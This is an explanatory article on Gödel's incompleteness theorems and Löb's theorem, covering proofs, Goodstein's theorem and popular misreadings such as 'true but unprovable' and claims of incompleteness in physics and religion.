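# Common misreadings of Gödel's incompleteness theorems in AI theory

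## What do Gödel's theorems and Löb's theorem say?

Gödel's incompleteness theorems are two results in mathematical logic about the limits of proof in formal systems of arithmetic. The first states that every consistent formal system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some sentence of arithmetic undecided, proving neither it nor its negation. The second states that such a system does not prove the sentence that expresses its own consistency. Kurt Gödel worked with one particular system in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica And Related Systems* (1931), and later logicians extended the results to every system that meets a few conditions. Löb's theorem, from 1955, extends the second theorem.

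Philosophers and AI researchers have used all three results in arguments about whether minds are machines, whether anyone could prove an AI system safe, and whether an AI system could trust a successor it builds. Many of these arguments misinterpret words such as "true", "provable" and "consistent", which have narrower meanings in logic than in conversation. According to *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021), an exposition for computer scientists, even well-written informal descriptions leave readers unclear about the first theorem's scope and its implications for AI.

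### Formal systems, truth and soundness

A formal system is a language, a set of axioms and a set of inference rules, specified precisely enough that a computer can check whether a given text is a proof. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. The letter T stands for any such system. A sentence is provable in T if it is the last sentence of some proof in T, so provability is relative to a particular system.

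The running example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard formal system for the natural numbers. Its language has a symbol 0, a symbol S for "the next number after", the signs +, × and =, and the usual logical symbols for "not", "and", "if", "for every" and "there is". The number 2 is written SS0. Two of the axioms are x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y). These are enough to prove that 1 + 1 = 2, because S0 + S0 equals S(S0 + 0) by the second axiom and S0 + 0 equals S0 by the first, so S0 + S0 equals SS0. PA also has an induction axiom for every formula A(x), which says that if A holds of 0, and holds of the next number whenever it holds of a number, then A holds of every number. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but a computer can easily check whether a given formula is one of them.

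Robinson Arithmetic, or Q, is a much weaker system than PA. It drops induction and adds only the axiom that every number except 0 comes right after another number. Q proves 0 + x = x for each particular number, such as 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2, but it does not prove the general sentence "0 + x = x for every x", which PA proves by induction.

A sentence of arithmetic is true if it holds in the standard model, which is the ordinary natural numbers 0, 1, 2, … with ordinary addition and multiplication. Smith (2009) uses the word in this sense in *Back to Basics*, a set of workshop notes on the theorems. The definition does not involve proofs, so "0 + x = x for every x" is true whether or not Q can prove it.

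Most of what follows uses two simple kinds of sentence. A Σ1 sentence has the form "some number passes this mechanical check", where the check on any one number always finishes. An example is "some x above 1 has x² = 2y² + 1 for a y below x", which is true because x = 3 and y = 2 satisfy it. A Π1 sentence has the form "every number passes this mechanical check". Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is Π1. So is the claim that no x above 0 has x² = 2y² for a y below x, which is equivalent to saying that √2 is irrational. The negation of a Π1 sentence is a Σ1 sentence. For example, if Goldbach's conjecture is false, some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes.

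Even the weak system Q proves every true Σ1 sentence, because some number passes the sentence's check and Q can reproduce the calculation for that number. There is no such guarantee for Π1 sentences, since checking every number would never end. But a false Π1 sentence has a counterexample that Q can verify. So if a system that contains Q does not refute a Π1 sentence, the sentence is true.

Consistency, Σ1-soundness and soundness are increasingly strong standards of trustworthiness for a system T. T is consistent if it proves no contradiction or, equivalently, if it does not prove 0 = 1, since everything follows from a contradiction. T is Σ1-sound if it proves no false Σ1 sentence, and sound if every sentence of arithmetic that it proves is true. PA is sound because its axioms are true of the natural numbers and its rules derive only truths from truths. Every sound system is Σ1-sound, and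 every Σ1-sound system is consistent, because an inconsistent system would prove the false Σ1 sentence 0 = 1.

Neither implication holds in reverse. For example, a toy system whose only axiom is S0 = 0 is unsound, because the axiom is false of the natural numbers. It is not even Σ1-sound, since calculation alone shows that S0 = 0 is false. But the system is consistent, because its axiom holds in a structure with a single object that is its own successor.

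### Two meanings of "complete"

A theory is complete, in the sense relevant to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, if it proves either the sentence or its negation for every sentence of its language. Q is incomplete because it proves neither "0 + x = x for every x" nor its negation, but this example is harmless because adding induction makes the sentence provable.

The word "complete" has another use, also associated with Gödel. In his 1929 doctoral thesis, he proved the completeness theorem for first-order logic, the logic in which "every" and "some" range over the objects under discussion. The theorem states that whatever is true in all models of a set of axioms is provable from those axioms, where a model is any structure in which all the axioms hold. Leon Henkin's *The Discovery of My Completeness Proofs* (1996) credits the thesis with the result and describes how Henkin found another proof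 18 years later.

A theory can be incomplete even though its underlying logic is complete. If PA leaves a sentence undecided, the completeness theorem implies that the sentence holds in some models of PA and fails in others. PA therefore has non-standard models, which contain all the natural numbers followed by further objects that the axioms cannot exclude. "True" in arithmetic means true in the standard model, while "provable in PA" is equivalent to "true in all models of PA", and the theorems concern the difference between the two.

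### How arithmetic comes to describe proofs

The language of PA refers only to numbers, not to sentences or proofs, so Gödel gave every sentence a number. For example, let 0, S and = have the symbol numbers 1, 2 and 3. The sentence S0=S0 is then the sequence 2, 1, 3, 2, 1. Using these as exponents on the first five primes gives the single number 2² × 3¹ × 5³ × 7² × 11¹ = 808,500, and factorising that number recovers the sentence. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences, so it gets a code number in the same way. The details of the coding do not matter as long as a computer can convert in both directions.

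A mechanical check on the numbers m and n can now decide whether m codes a proof in T of the sentence with code n, and arithmetic can express that check. The notation □φ stands for the Σ1 sentence "some number codes a proof of φ in T". If T contains Q and proves φ, then T also proves □φ, because the proof of φ has a code and verifying that code is a calculation. If T does not prove φ, then ¬□φ is a true Π1 sentence, but nothing so far guarantees that T proves it.

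The remaining ingredient is diagonalisation. Take a formula A(x) with a gap for a number, and fill the gap with the code of A(x) itself. Call the result the diagonalisation of A(x). Now let B(x) be the formula "the diagonalisation of the formula with code x is not provable in T", and let G be the diagonalisation of B(x). Unpacked, G amounts to the claim that the diagonalisation of B(x) is not provable in T. But the diagonalisation of B(x) is G. The argument is elementary enough for T to reproduce, and so T proves

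G ↔ ¬□G.

The diagonal lemma extends this construction from "not provable" to any property that arithmetic can express. It states that for every formula F(x) there is a sentence D such that T proves "D holds if and only if F holds of D's code".

The lemma shows that G is equivalent to the claim that G is not provable. The two have the same truth value, but they need not have the same meaning. Popular accounts therefore suggest too much when they describe G as a sentence that says "I am not provable", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out. The proofs below use only the equivalence.

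### The first theorem

Let T be a formal system, so that a computer can recognise its axioms, and let T contain Q or be able to translate Q into its own language, as set theory can. Then:

- if T is consistent, T does not prove G;
- if T is Σ1-sound, T does not prove ¬G.

For the first half, suppose T proves G. Then T also proves □G, because the proof of G can be checked within T. But T proves G ↔ ¬□G, and hence ¬□G, so T is inconsistent.

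For the second half, suppose T proves ¬G. By the same equivalence, T proves □G. Since □G is a Σ1 sentence and T is Σ1-sound, □G is true, which means T proves G. Then T proves both G and ¬G, which no Σ1-sound system does.

Gödel himself assumed ω-consistency for the second half. A system violates this condition if it proves "some number has property A" but also proves, separately for each number 0, 1, 2 and so on, that it lacks A. Gödel chose the condition because it can be stated in terms of proofs, without the word "true". For systems with slightly more arithmetic than Q, ω-consistency implies Σ1-soundness, but Smith notes that some Σ1-sound systems are ω-inconsistent. Such a system must prove something false, so a system can be Σ1-sound without being sound.

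Consistency alone is not enough for the second half, because some consistent systems refute their own Gödel sentences. Barkley Rosser's 1936 paper *Extensions of some theorems of Gödel and Church* solves this by using a different sentence, R, which is equivalent in T to "for every proof of R in T, there is a proof of ¬R with a code no larger". Suppose a consistent T proves R, by a proof with code m. Then no proof of ¬R exists, and T can verify by checking the numbers up to m that none of them codes one. The proof of R with code m is therefore a counterexample to the quoted statement, so T proves ¬R, a contradiction. Suppose instead that T proves ¬R, by a proof with code m. Then no number up to m codes a proof of R, and T can verify this too. Any proof of R would therefore have a code larger than m, which codes a proof of ¬R. The quoted statement follows, so T proves R, again a contradiction.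 With R in place of G, the first theorem needs only consistency, computable axioms and enough arithmetic.

The theorem needs each of these hypotheses. The theory of addition alone, without multiplication, is complete, and so is the elementary theory of the real numbers; neither contains enough arithmetic about the natural numbers. Taking all the true sentences of arithmetic as axioms also gives a complete and consistent theory, and it contains Q. But by the theorem no computer can recognise its axioms, so it is not a formal system. An inconsistent system is trivially complete because it proves every sentence.

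If T is consistent, G is true. The first half of the theorem shows that no number codes a proof of G, and G, as built above, is true in the standard model exactly when no number does. This argument depends on how G was built. Smith shows that an unsound system, which may prove false equivalences, can also prove "H ↔ ¬□H" for a false sentence H. Smith notes that well-known textbooks have wrongly inferred that a Gödel sentence is true merely because T proves the equivalence.

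Gödel first reached incompleteness through a different argument, which explicitly uses the notion of truth. Kennedy reconstructs it in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*. Suppose some formula of arithmetic held of exactly the codes of true sentences. Applying the diagonal lemma to its negation would give a sentence that is true if and only if it is not true, which is impossible. So arithmetic cannot define arithmetical truth, a result usually attributed to Alfred Tarski. But arithmetic can define provability in T. The true sentences and the provable ones are therefore different collections, and if T is sound, so that everything provable is true, some truths must be unprovable in T. This argument is shorter than the published proof, but it assumes soundness and does not identify a particular undecided sentence. Gödel left it out of the 1931 paper and later blamed the philosophical prejudices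 of the time, when many logicians were suspicious of any notion of mathematical truth beyond proof.

### The second theorem

Let Con(T) be the sentence ¬□(0=1), which states in arithmetical terms that T has no proof of 0 = 1. The second theorem is that if T is consistent and contains Q together with induction for Σ1 formulas, then T does not prove Con(T). PA contains far more arithmetic than this.

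The second theorem follows from proving the first half of the first theorem inside T. That half is the statement that if T is consistent, G is not provable in T, and its proof uses only elementary reasoning about codes. A system with enough induction can reproduce this reasoning, so T proves Con(T) → ¬□G. Since ¬□G is equivalent to G, T proves Con(T) → G. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which is impossible if T is consistent. John von Neumann, who heard Gödel announce the first theorem in Königsberg in September 1930, independently noticed this consequence and wrote to Gödel about it that November.

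T also proves the converse, G → Con(T), so Con(T) and G are equivalent in T, and a Σ1-sound T neither proves nor refutes Con(T). It follows that T proves Con(T) ↔ ¬□Con(T), even though Con(T) wasn't built by diagonalisation and doesn't look self-referential.

The result depends on how one writes "provable" in arithmetic. If a rival notion modelled on Rosser's sentence replaces □, T can prove the resulting "consistency" sentence. Logicians therefore list the properties of □ that the proof requires. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave a clumsy list in 1939; the one now standard goes back to Martin Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*. It has three derivability conditions, for all sentences φ and ψ:

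- D1: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- D2: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3: T proves □φ → □□φ.

D1 means that if T proves φ, then T also proves that φ is provable in T. D2 means that T proves that if φ → ψ and φ are both provable in T, then so is ψ. D3 means that D1 can itself be proved within T, and showing this is the laborious part of proving the second theorem.

D1 applies only to sentences that T has proved, though it is easily misread as giving T the implication φ → □φ for every sentence φ. If T proved G → □G, it could refute G, because it also proves that G is equivalent to ¬□G. A Σ1-sound system does not refute G.

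### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Henkin asked about the mirror image of Gödel's sentence. Let H be a sentence for which T proves H ↔ □H, so that H is equivalent to its own provability. Is H provable or undecided? Nothing obvious settles the matter, since H would be true if provable and false if not. Löb showed that H is provable. The referee of Löb's paper, who turned out to be Henkin, noticed that the argument established something more general, and the general statement is now Löb's theorem:

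if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

For each sentence φ in T's language, □φ → φ means that if T proves φ, then φ. Together, these sentences form the soundness schema, which logicians call local reflection. T's language has no single sentence that means "everything T proves is true", because arithmetic cannot define its own truth. For a sound system such as PA, every instance of the schema is true, but PA does not prove them all.

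The proof of Löb's theorem needs only the diagonal lemma and the three conditions. Every numbered line is a sentence that T proves.

1. □φ → φ. This is the assumption.
2. γ ↔ (□γ → φ). The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence γ equivalent to "if γ is provable, then φ".
3. □(γ → (□γ → φ)). T has proved the left-to-right half of line 2, so by D1 it proves that this half is provable.
4. □γ → □(□γ → φ). D2 moves the box across the first arrow: from a proof of γ one gets a proof of □γ → φ.
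5. □γ → (□□γ → □φ). D2 again, now applied to the arrow inside the box on the right.
6. □γ → □□γ. This is D3 for the sentence γ.
7. □γ → □φ. Line 6 supplies the middle condition of line 5, which drops out. A proof of γ would yield a proof of φ.
8. □γ → φ. The assumption in line 1 turns □φ into φ.
9. γ. Line 8 is the right-hand side of the equivalence in line 2, so its left-hand side follows.
10. □γ. T has just proved γ, and D1 applies.
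11. φ. Lines 8 and 10 give it directly.

Lines 2 to 7 hold for every sentence φ. The proof uses the assumption only at line 8, to move within T from the provability of φ to φ itself, and that one step is enough to produce a proof of φ.

Löb also gave a version in ordinary language, at the referee's suggestion. Consider the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A", where A is any claim. If the sentence is true, then A is true. This is exactly what the sentence asserts, so the sentence is true, and therefore A is true. The argument is a paradox in English because it proves every claim. T avoids the paradox because "provable" replaces "true", and φ does not always follow from □φ in T.

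The converse of Löb's theorem is trivial, since a system that proves φ also proves any conditional ending in φ, including □φ → φ. Together, the theorem and its converse show that T proves □φ → φ for exactly those φ that it proves. PA proves "if PA proves that 1 + 1 = 2, then 1 + 1 = 2", because it proves that 1 + 1 = 2. If PA proved "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture holds", it would also prove Goldbach's conjecture. The arguments about AI agents that rely on their successors' proofs start from this limit on what a system can prove about its own proofs.

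Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is 0 = 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes. Suppose T proves Con(T), that is, ¬□(0=1). Since "not P" implies "if P then Q" for any Q, T also proves □(0=1) → 0=1. By Löb's theorem, T then proves 0 = 1, so T is inconsistent. Therefore, a consistent T does not prove Con(T).

The second theorem also implies Löb's theorem. Suppose T does not prove φ. Then T with ¬φ as an extra axiom is consistent, so by the second theorem this larger system does not prove its own consistency. But the larger system is consistent exactly when T does not prove φ, and this equivalence is elementary enough for T to prove. So T with ¬φ does not prove ¬□φ. This means T does not prove ¬φ → ¬□φ, or equivalently its contrapositive, □φ → φ.

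The same reasoning applies to any sentence φ, not just 0 = 1. If T proved ¬□φ, it would also prove □φ → φ. It would then prove φ by Löb's theorem and □φ by D1, which contradicts ¬□φ. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that any particular sentence is unprovable in it.

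## Did Gödel show that some truths can never be proved?

No. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic fails to prove some true sentence, but another system may prove that sentence. The popular summary, "there are true statements that cannot be proved", leaves out the qualifier "in a given system".

Some popular accounts specify that the truths can't be proved from particular axioms, while others omit this qualification. Wolchover (2026), in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, includes it, writing of true statements that "don't logically follow from those axioms". The logician Solomon Feferman, reviewing a biography of Gödel for the London Review of Books in 2006, counted the idea of mathematical truths "which can never be proved" among the misconceptions about the theorem. His lecture that year, *The nature and significance of Gödel's incompleteness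 theorems* (Feferman, 2006), gives a one-line version that ends "can't be proved (in the system)". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also calls the unqualified version a common misunderstanding.

The evidence that the error is common comes from experts' observations. In *Gödel on the net*, the logician Torkel Franzén reports finding misuses of the theorem in newsgroups about politics, religion and hip-hop as well as logic. Richard Zach, who reviewed Franzén's 2005 book on the subject, writes that teachers also meet such misconceptions in their students. Neither measured how many people hold each misconception.

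### Unprovable in which system?

PA does not prove its Gödel sentence G, but it proves Con(PA) → G. The system PA + Con(PA) therefore proves G in one more step. The added axiom, Con(PA), is true because PA is sound and hence consistent.

An even easier way to prove G is to add it as an axiom. This works for any sentence, true or false, so being provable in some formal system means very little. The interesting question is what follows from axioms that mathematicians have reason to accept.

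PA + Con(PA) has its own Gödel sentence, which it does not prove. Adding the consistency of PA + Con(PA) as an axiom makes that sentence provable, but the new system has a Gödel sentence too. Even if infinitely many such axioms are added at once, the result is still a formal system as long as a computer can recognise the axioms, so the first theorem applies to it. Logicians call PA "essentially incomplete" because no consistent formal system that extends it is complete.

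It is easy to confuse two claims here:

- For every acceptable system, there is a truth that the system does not prove.
- There is a truth that no acceptable system proves.

Gödel's theorem establishes that for every acceptable system there is a truth it cannot prove. It does not follow that there is a truth that every acceptable system fails to prove, although the two claims differ only in the order of "every" and "there is". Similarly, every number has a larger number, but no number is larger than all the others. Nobody has shown that any particular truth is unprovable in all acceptable systems.

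The popular summary could still be correct, but it needs a further premise. If a single sound formal system captured every proof that mathematicians could ever accept, its Gödel sentence would be a truth that they could never prove. Gödel considered this possibility in a 1951 lecture and concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are "absolutely unsolvable" problems about whole-number equations. He was inclined to think that no such problems exist, but acknowledged that the theorems do not rule them out.

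The philosophers W. V. Quine and Joseph Ullian drew a more modest conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they argued that even the truths of elementary number theory presumably do not all follow by self-evident steps from self-evident truths. This also assumes that a computer could in principle list the self-evident truths. Hilary Putnam defended an assumption of this kind. He thought it incredible that infinitely many irreducibly different principles could be evident to a human mind. His claim about people is plausible, but it is not part of Gödel's theorem.

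In one sense, some truths are also out of reach at present. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC), the standard axiom system for mathematics, suffices for all ordinary mathematical proofs. If ZFC is consistent, it too cannot prove some arithmetical truths. Proving them takes methods beyond ZFC, and according to the encyclopedia, mathematicians today would not regard such proofs as unproblematic and conclusive, though what they regard as conclusive can change.

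### How does anyone know that G is true?

A reader of the blog post *Godel in a nutshell* (2009) pointed out that anyone who shows that G is "true but unprovable" has just proved G. This probably confuses many people. Specifying the system resolves the puzzle, because G is unprovable in PA, and the argument for its truth assumes that PA is consistent, which PA does not prove.

People who conclude that G is true add only their belief that PA is consistent, since the rest of the argument can be carried out within PA. They have good grounds for that belief, because the axioms of PA are true of the natural numbers. But these grounds do not carry over to every system. If T is inconsistent, for example, it proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence. That sentence is then false, because it is equivalent to the claim that T does not prove it.

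There is no general way to tell which case applies. The blog post *more gödel* quotes an example from Franzén's book in which T is PA with Goldbach's conjecture added as an axiom. If the conjecture is true, all of T's axioms are true, so T is consistent. If it is false, PA can verify a counterexample, so T is inconsistent. Knowing that T's Gödel sentence is true would therefore require knowing that Goldbach's conjecture is true. Franzén writes that we have "no inkling" of how to see this by stepping outside the system.

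### "Undecided" does not mean "true"

The phrase "true but unprovable" also encourages the mistaken idea that any sentence a system leaves undecided must be true. If PA leaves a sentence undecided, it leaves the negation undecided too, and one of the two is false. For example, PA proves neither G nor ¬G, and ¬G is false.

For some sentences, however, such as Goldbach's conjecture, one can infer truth from the absence of a refutation. Suppose some even number n above 2 is not the sum of two primes. Only finitely many pairs of positive whole numbers add up to n, and PA can prove that each pair includes a number that is not prime. PA would therefore refute the conjecture. So if PA does not refute Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is true. Smith (2009) gave this answer on the website AskPhilosophers to a reader who asked whether the conjecture might be true but need additional axioms.

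A proof that PA leaves Goldbach's conjecture undecided would therefore also prove the conjecture. Such a proof would have to use more than PA, since PA cannot prove of any sentence that it is unprovable in PA.

The argument works for every Π1 sentence but fails for other kinds. For example, ¬G is a Σ1 sentence that PA does not refute, because refuting it would amount to proving G, yet ¬G is false. In general, any Σ1 sentence that PA leaves undecided is false, because PA proves every true Σ1 sentence.

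For more complicated sentences, we can't infer truth or falsity from the fact that PA leaves them undecided. One example is the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. This means that for every number there is a larger twin pair. If the claim were false, there would be a last pair, but no finite calculation could confirm that it was the last. So PA might fail to refute the claim even if it were false.

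In set theory, it may not even be clear that an undecided sentence has a truth value. The continuum hypothesis states that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the set of natural numbers or the set of all real numbers. If ZFC is consistent, it can neither refute this hypothesis, as Gödel showed, nor prove it, as Paul Cohen showed in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts this case with Gödel sentences, whose truth follows from the consistency of the system. Cohen's result does not indicate whether the continuum hypothesis is true, false or neither.

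A related error is to suspect that a problem is undecidable because it has resisted proof for a long time. An early version of *Gödel's Theorem*, an entry in the online notebooks of the statistician Cosma Shalizi, stated that nobody knows what the Gödel sentences of PA are, though people have suspicions about Goldbach's conjecture. Shalizi later added a correction. Gödel's proof shows how to construct such a sentence, and it provides no information about Goldbach's conjecture. Karazoupis (2026) still treated the conjecture as open in December 2026, in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

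Feferman noted in 2006 that nobody had shown any famous unsolved problem of this kind, such as the Riemann hypothesis, to be independent of PA. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee working with AI models proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Some people speculated that Fermat's last theorem was hard to prove because it was independent of PA, until Andrew Wiles proved it with methods that go far beyond arithmetic. Feferman observed that there may still be a purely arithmetical proof of the theorem.

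### A truth that PA misses: Goodstein's theorem

G is of little interest apart from its role in Gödel's proof. Goodstein's theorem is a more natural example of a truth that PA does not prove. Mathematicians know it is true because they have proved it in stronger systems.

The theorem concerns sequences of whole numbers. Start with any whole number and write it as a sum of powers of 2, then write the exponents in the same way, and their exponents too, until no number larger than 2 appears. For example, 4 is 2². Then replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1, which turns 4 into 3³ − 1 = 26. Write the result in the same way using powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1 again, and continue with larger and larger bases. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps growing for a very long time. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944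 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0, though the one starting from 4 takes more than 2^400,000,000 steps.

The proof assigns an infinite ordinal to each term by replacing the current base with ω, the first infinite ordinal. Ordinals extend the natural numbers and, like them, do not allow an endless descent. The terms above receive these ordinals:

| Term | In its current base | Ordinal |
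|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

Changing the base does not change the ordinal, because ω replaces the base in either case. Subtracting 1 makes the ordinal smaller, so the ordinals decrease at every step even while the numbers grow. Since ordinals cannot decrease forever, the sequence must end, and it can end only at 0.

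PA can prove the theorem for any particular starting number. For example, "the sequence from 4 reaches 0" is a true Σ1 sentence, so even the weak system Q proves it in principle. But Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number.

Goodstein's proof relies on the principle that the ordinals below a limit called ε₀ contain no endless descending sequence. Gerhard Gentzen had shown in the 1930s that adding a form of this principle to elementary arithmetic yields a proof of Con(PA). The second theorem then implies that PA does not prove the principle. PA might still have proved Goodstein's theorem in some other way, but Kirby and Paris's result ruled this out. Set theory proves both the principle and Goodstein's theorem.

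Logicians disagree about how much such examples matter to ordinary mathematics. Feferman thought their significance was unclear, because none of the natural-looking statements known to be independent of PA had interested mathematicians beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls Goodstein's theorem certainly natural, since Goodstein stated and proved it decades before anyone showed that it was unprovable in PA.

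### Is truth just provability?

Some people make the opposite error and equate truth with provability. *Goldbach's Conjecture*, an article in the Irish Mathematical Society's bulletin, correctly describes the first theorem as a limit on any given system of axioms, but suggests that additional axioms "may make such statements true". A new axiom can make a sentence provable but cannot change whether it is true. For example, adding ¬G to PA produces a consistent system that proves ¬G, even though ¬G is false.

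Suppose that "true" meant "provable in PA". PA proves "G or ¬G", as it does for every sentence, but it proves neither G nor ¬G, so the whole sentence would be true although neither half was. The first theorem's conclusion that PA does not prove G can be written in arithmetic as ¬□G, which PA does not prove either. Someone who equates truth with provability in PA therefore could not accept that conclusion as true.

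This argument does not refute intuitionists, who explain mathematical truth in terms of proof. They mean proof by any correct method, not just proof within one formal system.

Calling a mathematical statement "true" also commits us to less than people sometimes suppose. Franzén pointed out in *Goedel*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, that "Goldbach's conjecture is true" is equivalent to Goldbach's conjecture itself. Instead of saying "the conjecture may be true but unprovable in ZFC", we can say that ZFC may not prove the conjecture even if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a claim that anyone who understands the conjecture can understand.

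For a similar reason, the first theorem does not support Platonism, the view that numbers exist independently of us. Feferman argued in the London Review of Books that the theorem only appears to support it, because the phrase "true but not provable" presupposes a notion of truth.

A more sophisticated version of the error is to treat truth as relative to a model. By the completeness theorem, PA proves exactly the sentences that hold in all its models. If "true" meant "true in every model of PA", every truth would be provable in PA, and the first incompleteness theorem would seem to be only a matter of how "true" is defined.

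In a model of PA where G is false, some object satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of G". For each natural number, PA proves that the number does not code such a proof. The object must therefore be a non-standard element, which comes after all the natural numbers. It does not correspond to any actual proof, because every actual proof has a natural number as its code.

PA also proves that G is equivalent to Con(PA), so Con(PA) fails in this model too. Someone who thinks G is neither true nor false because it holds in some models and fails in others should therefore also think there is no fact about whether PA is consistent. That is hard to accept, since the question is only whether any finite list of sentences is a PA proof of 0 = 1. The relative view is easier to defend for the continuum hypothesis, which concerns arbitrary infinite sets.

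PA remains consistent if one adds either Con(PA) or ¬Con(PA). Only one of these additions is true, and a consistent system can prove falsehoods. Zach recounts an error from Franzén's catalogue, in which some people take the consistency of both extensions as a sign of a "postmodern condition" where incompatible kinds of mathematics exist side by side.

### Where the theorems do not apply

Wolchover's article also states that no formal system of mathematics can be complete, which is too broad. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the theory of addition alone is complete, and Thoralf Skolem showed in 1930 that the theory of multiplication alone is too. The first incompleteness theorem applies only to systems that can express both operations.

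The elementary theory of the real numbers includes both addition and multiplication, yet it is complete. Tarski proved this with a method that a computer can use to decide every sentence of the theory. The method removes the words "every" and "some" from a formula step by step. For example, "some x satisfies x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to b² − 4c ≥ 0, which no longer contains x. Once all such words are gone from a sentence, a calculation shows whether it is true.

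Although the real numbers include the natural numbers, they are easier to handle because no formula in the language of this theory picks out the natural numbers from the other reals. The theory therefore cannot express statements such as Goldbach's conjecture, and Gödel's coding of proofs cannot be carried out in it. Tarski also showed that elementary Euclidean geometry is complete.

The physicists Freeman Dyson and Stephen Hawking argued that because the laws of physics include arithmetic, Gödel's theorem rules out a complete theory of physics. Feferman replied that a physical theory that includes arithmetic would leave some sentences of arithmetic undecided, but that its specifically physical laws could still be complete. Franzén made the same objection. Zach agrees with it but thinks Franzén dismissed the argument too quickly, because it is unclear which statements count as physical and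 what it would mean for a physical theory to be complete. Until someone settles those questions, the theorem does not establish Dyson and Hawking's conclusion.

Applications to religion and everyday belief have even less to do with the theorem. Franzén's examples include the claim that the Bible must be either inconsistent or incomplete. The theorem does not apply to the Bible, which is not a formal system of arithmetic and has no list of axioms or rules of inference that a computer could check. The Bible is incomplete in the logician's sense because it does not settle every question about numbers, but this is obvious without Gödel's theorem.

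Most of what people believe is not deduced from axioms. *Gödel's Theorem* points out that such deduction is only one source of knowledge, and not a very common one even in the sciences. A biologist who wants to know whether a drug works runs a trial, and theorems about unprovable sentences of arithmetic do not limit what the trial can show.

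## If a system is consistent, is what it proves true?

A consistent system can prove false sentences, because it only has to avoid contradictions, and false sentences need not contradict each other. PA with ¬G added is an example. Logicians usually add ¬Con(PA) instead of ¬G, but the resulting system proves the same sentences, because PA proves that G and Con(PA) are equivalent.

### A consistent system that proves its own inconsistency

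Let U be PA with the extra axiom ¬Con(PA), which is the Σ1 sentence "some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". Assume PA is consistent.

If PA is consistent, so is U, the system formed by adding the axiom ¬Con(PA) to PA. If U proved a contradiction, PA would refute the added axiom and so prove Con(PA), which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

But the extra axiom is false. A computer program that goes through all PA proofs one by one and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1 will run forever, but U proves that it halts.

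U even proves ¬Con(U). Every axiom of PA is an axiom of U, so any PA proof of 0 = 1 would also be a U proof of 0 = 1. This fact is elementary enough for U to prove, and together with the extra axiom, ¬Con(PA), it implies ¬Con(U).

Solovay (2004) gave this example in *PA is consistent*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, in reply to a question about whether a consistent theory can prove a false sentence. Solovay noted that readers who doubt PA's consistency can replace PA with Q. The argument then needs only primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak system that logicians often treat as unproblematic.

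*A Theory That Proves Its Own Inconsistency* (2024) points out that such a theory proves a certain kind of number exists but cannot produce an example. U proves that some number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1, but for each particular number, U also proves that it does not code one. U is therefore ω-inconsistent, so it fails the condition Gödel assumed in 1931.

For the rest of this example, let □ mean provability in U. U can prove that everything follows from a contradiction, so it proves □φ for every sentence φ. But U does not prove every φ. So when a system proves that φ is provable in it, this does not guarantee that the system proves φ, unless the system is Σ1-sound.

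U also refutes its own Gödel sentence, which is equivalent to Con(U), but U is still incomplete. Van Oosten (2013), in *Is PA + ~Con(PA) a complete theory?*, explains that U leaves its Rosser sentence undecided, because Rosser's argument requires only consistency. Assadi and Salehi (2020), in *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences*, show that in a system like U every false Π1 sentence φ satisfies the Gödel sentence's equivalence, φ ↔ ¬□φ. Even 0 = 1 satisfies it, because U refutes both sides.

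### How such a system can have a model

By the completeness theorem, U has a model M. *Some stuff about models of PA+~Con(PA)* (Pruss, 2025) explains that this is less strange than it sounds because the object p that satisfies "x codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA" is a non-standard element, as it is in any model of PA where G is false.

Nobody could write out the "proof" that p codes, because either its number of lines is greater than every ordinary number or at least one line is longer than any actual sentence. In M, p still satisfies the formula for "finite sequence" because lengths in M can also be non-standard.

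If PA is consistent, ¬Con(PA) is false in the standard model but true in some nonstandard model of PA. A consistent system's theorems are all true together in some model, but that model may not be the natural numbers.

### The case where consistency is enough

U's false axiom is a Σ1 sentence. A consistent system that contains Q cannot prove a false Π1 sentence.

A consistent system T that extends Robinson arithmetic (Q) cannot prove a false Π₁ sentence, meaning a false claim that every natural number has some mechanically checkable property. A false sentence of this kind has a counterexample that Q can verify, so if T proved the sentence, it would also prove its negation and be inconsistent.

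The proof assumes nothing about T's other axioms. If U proved Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture would be true, even though U has a false axiom.

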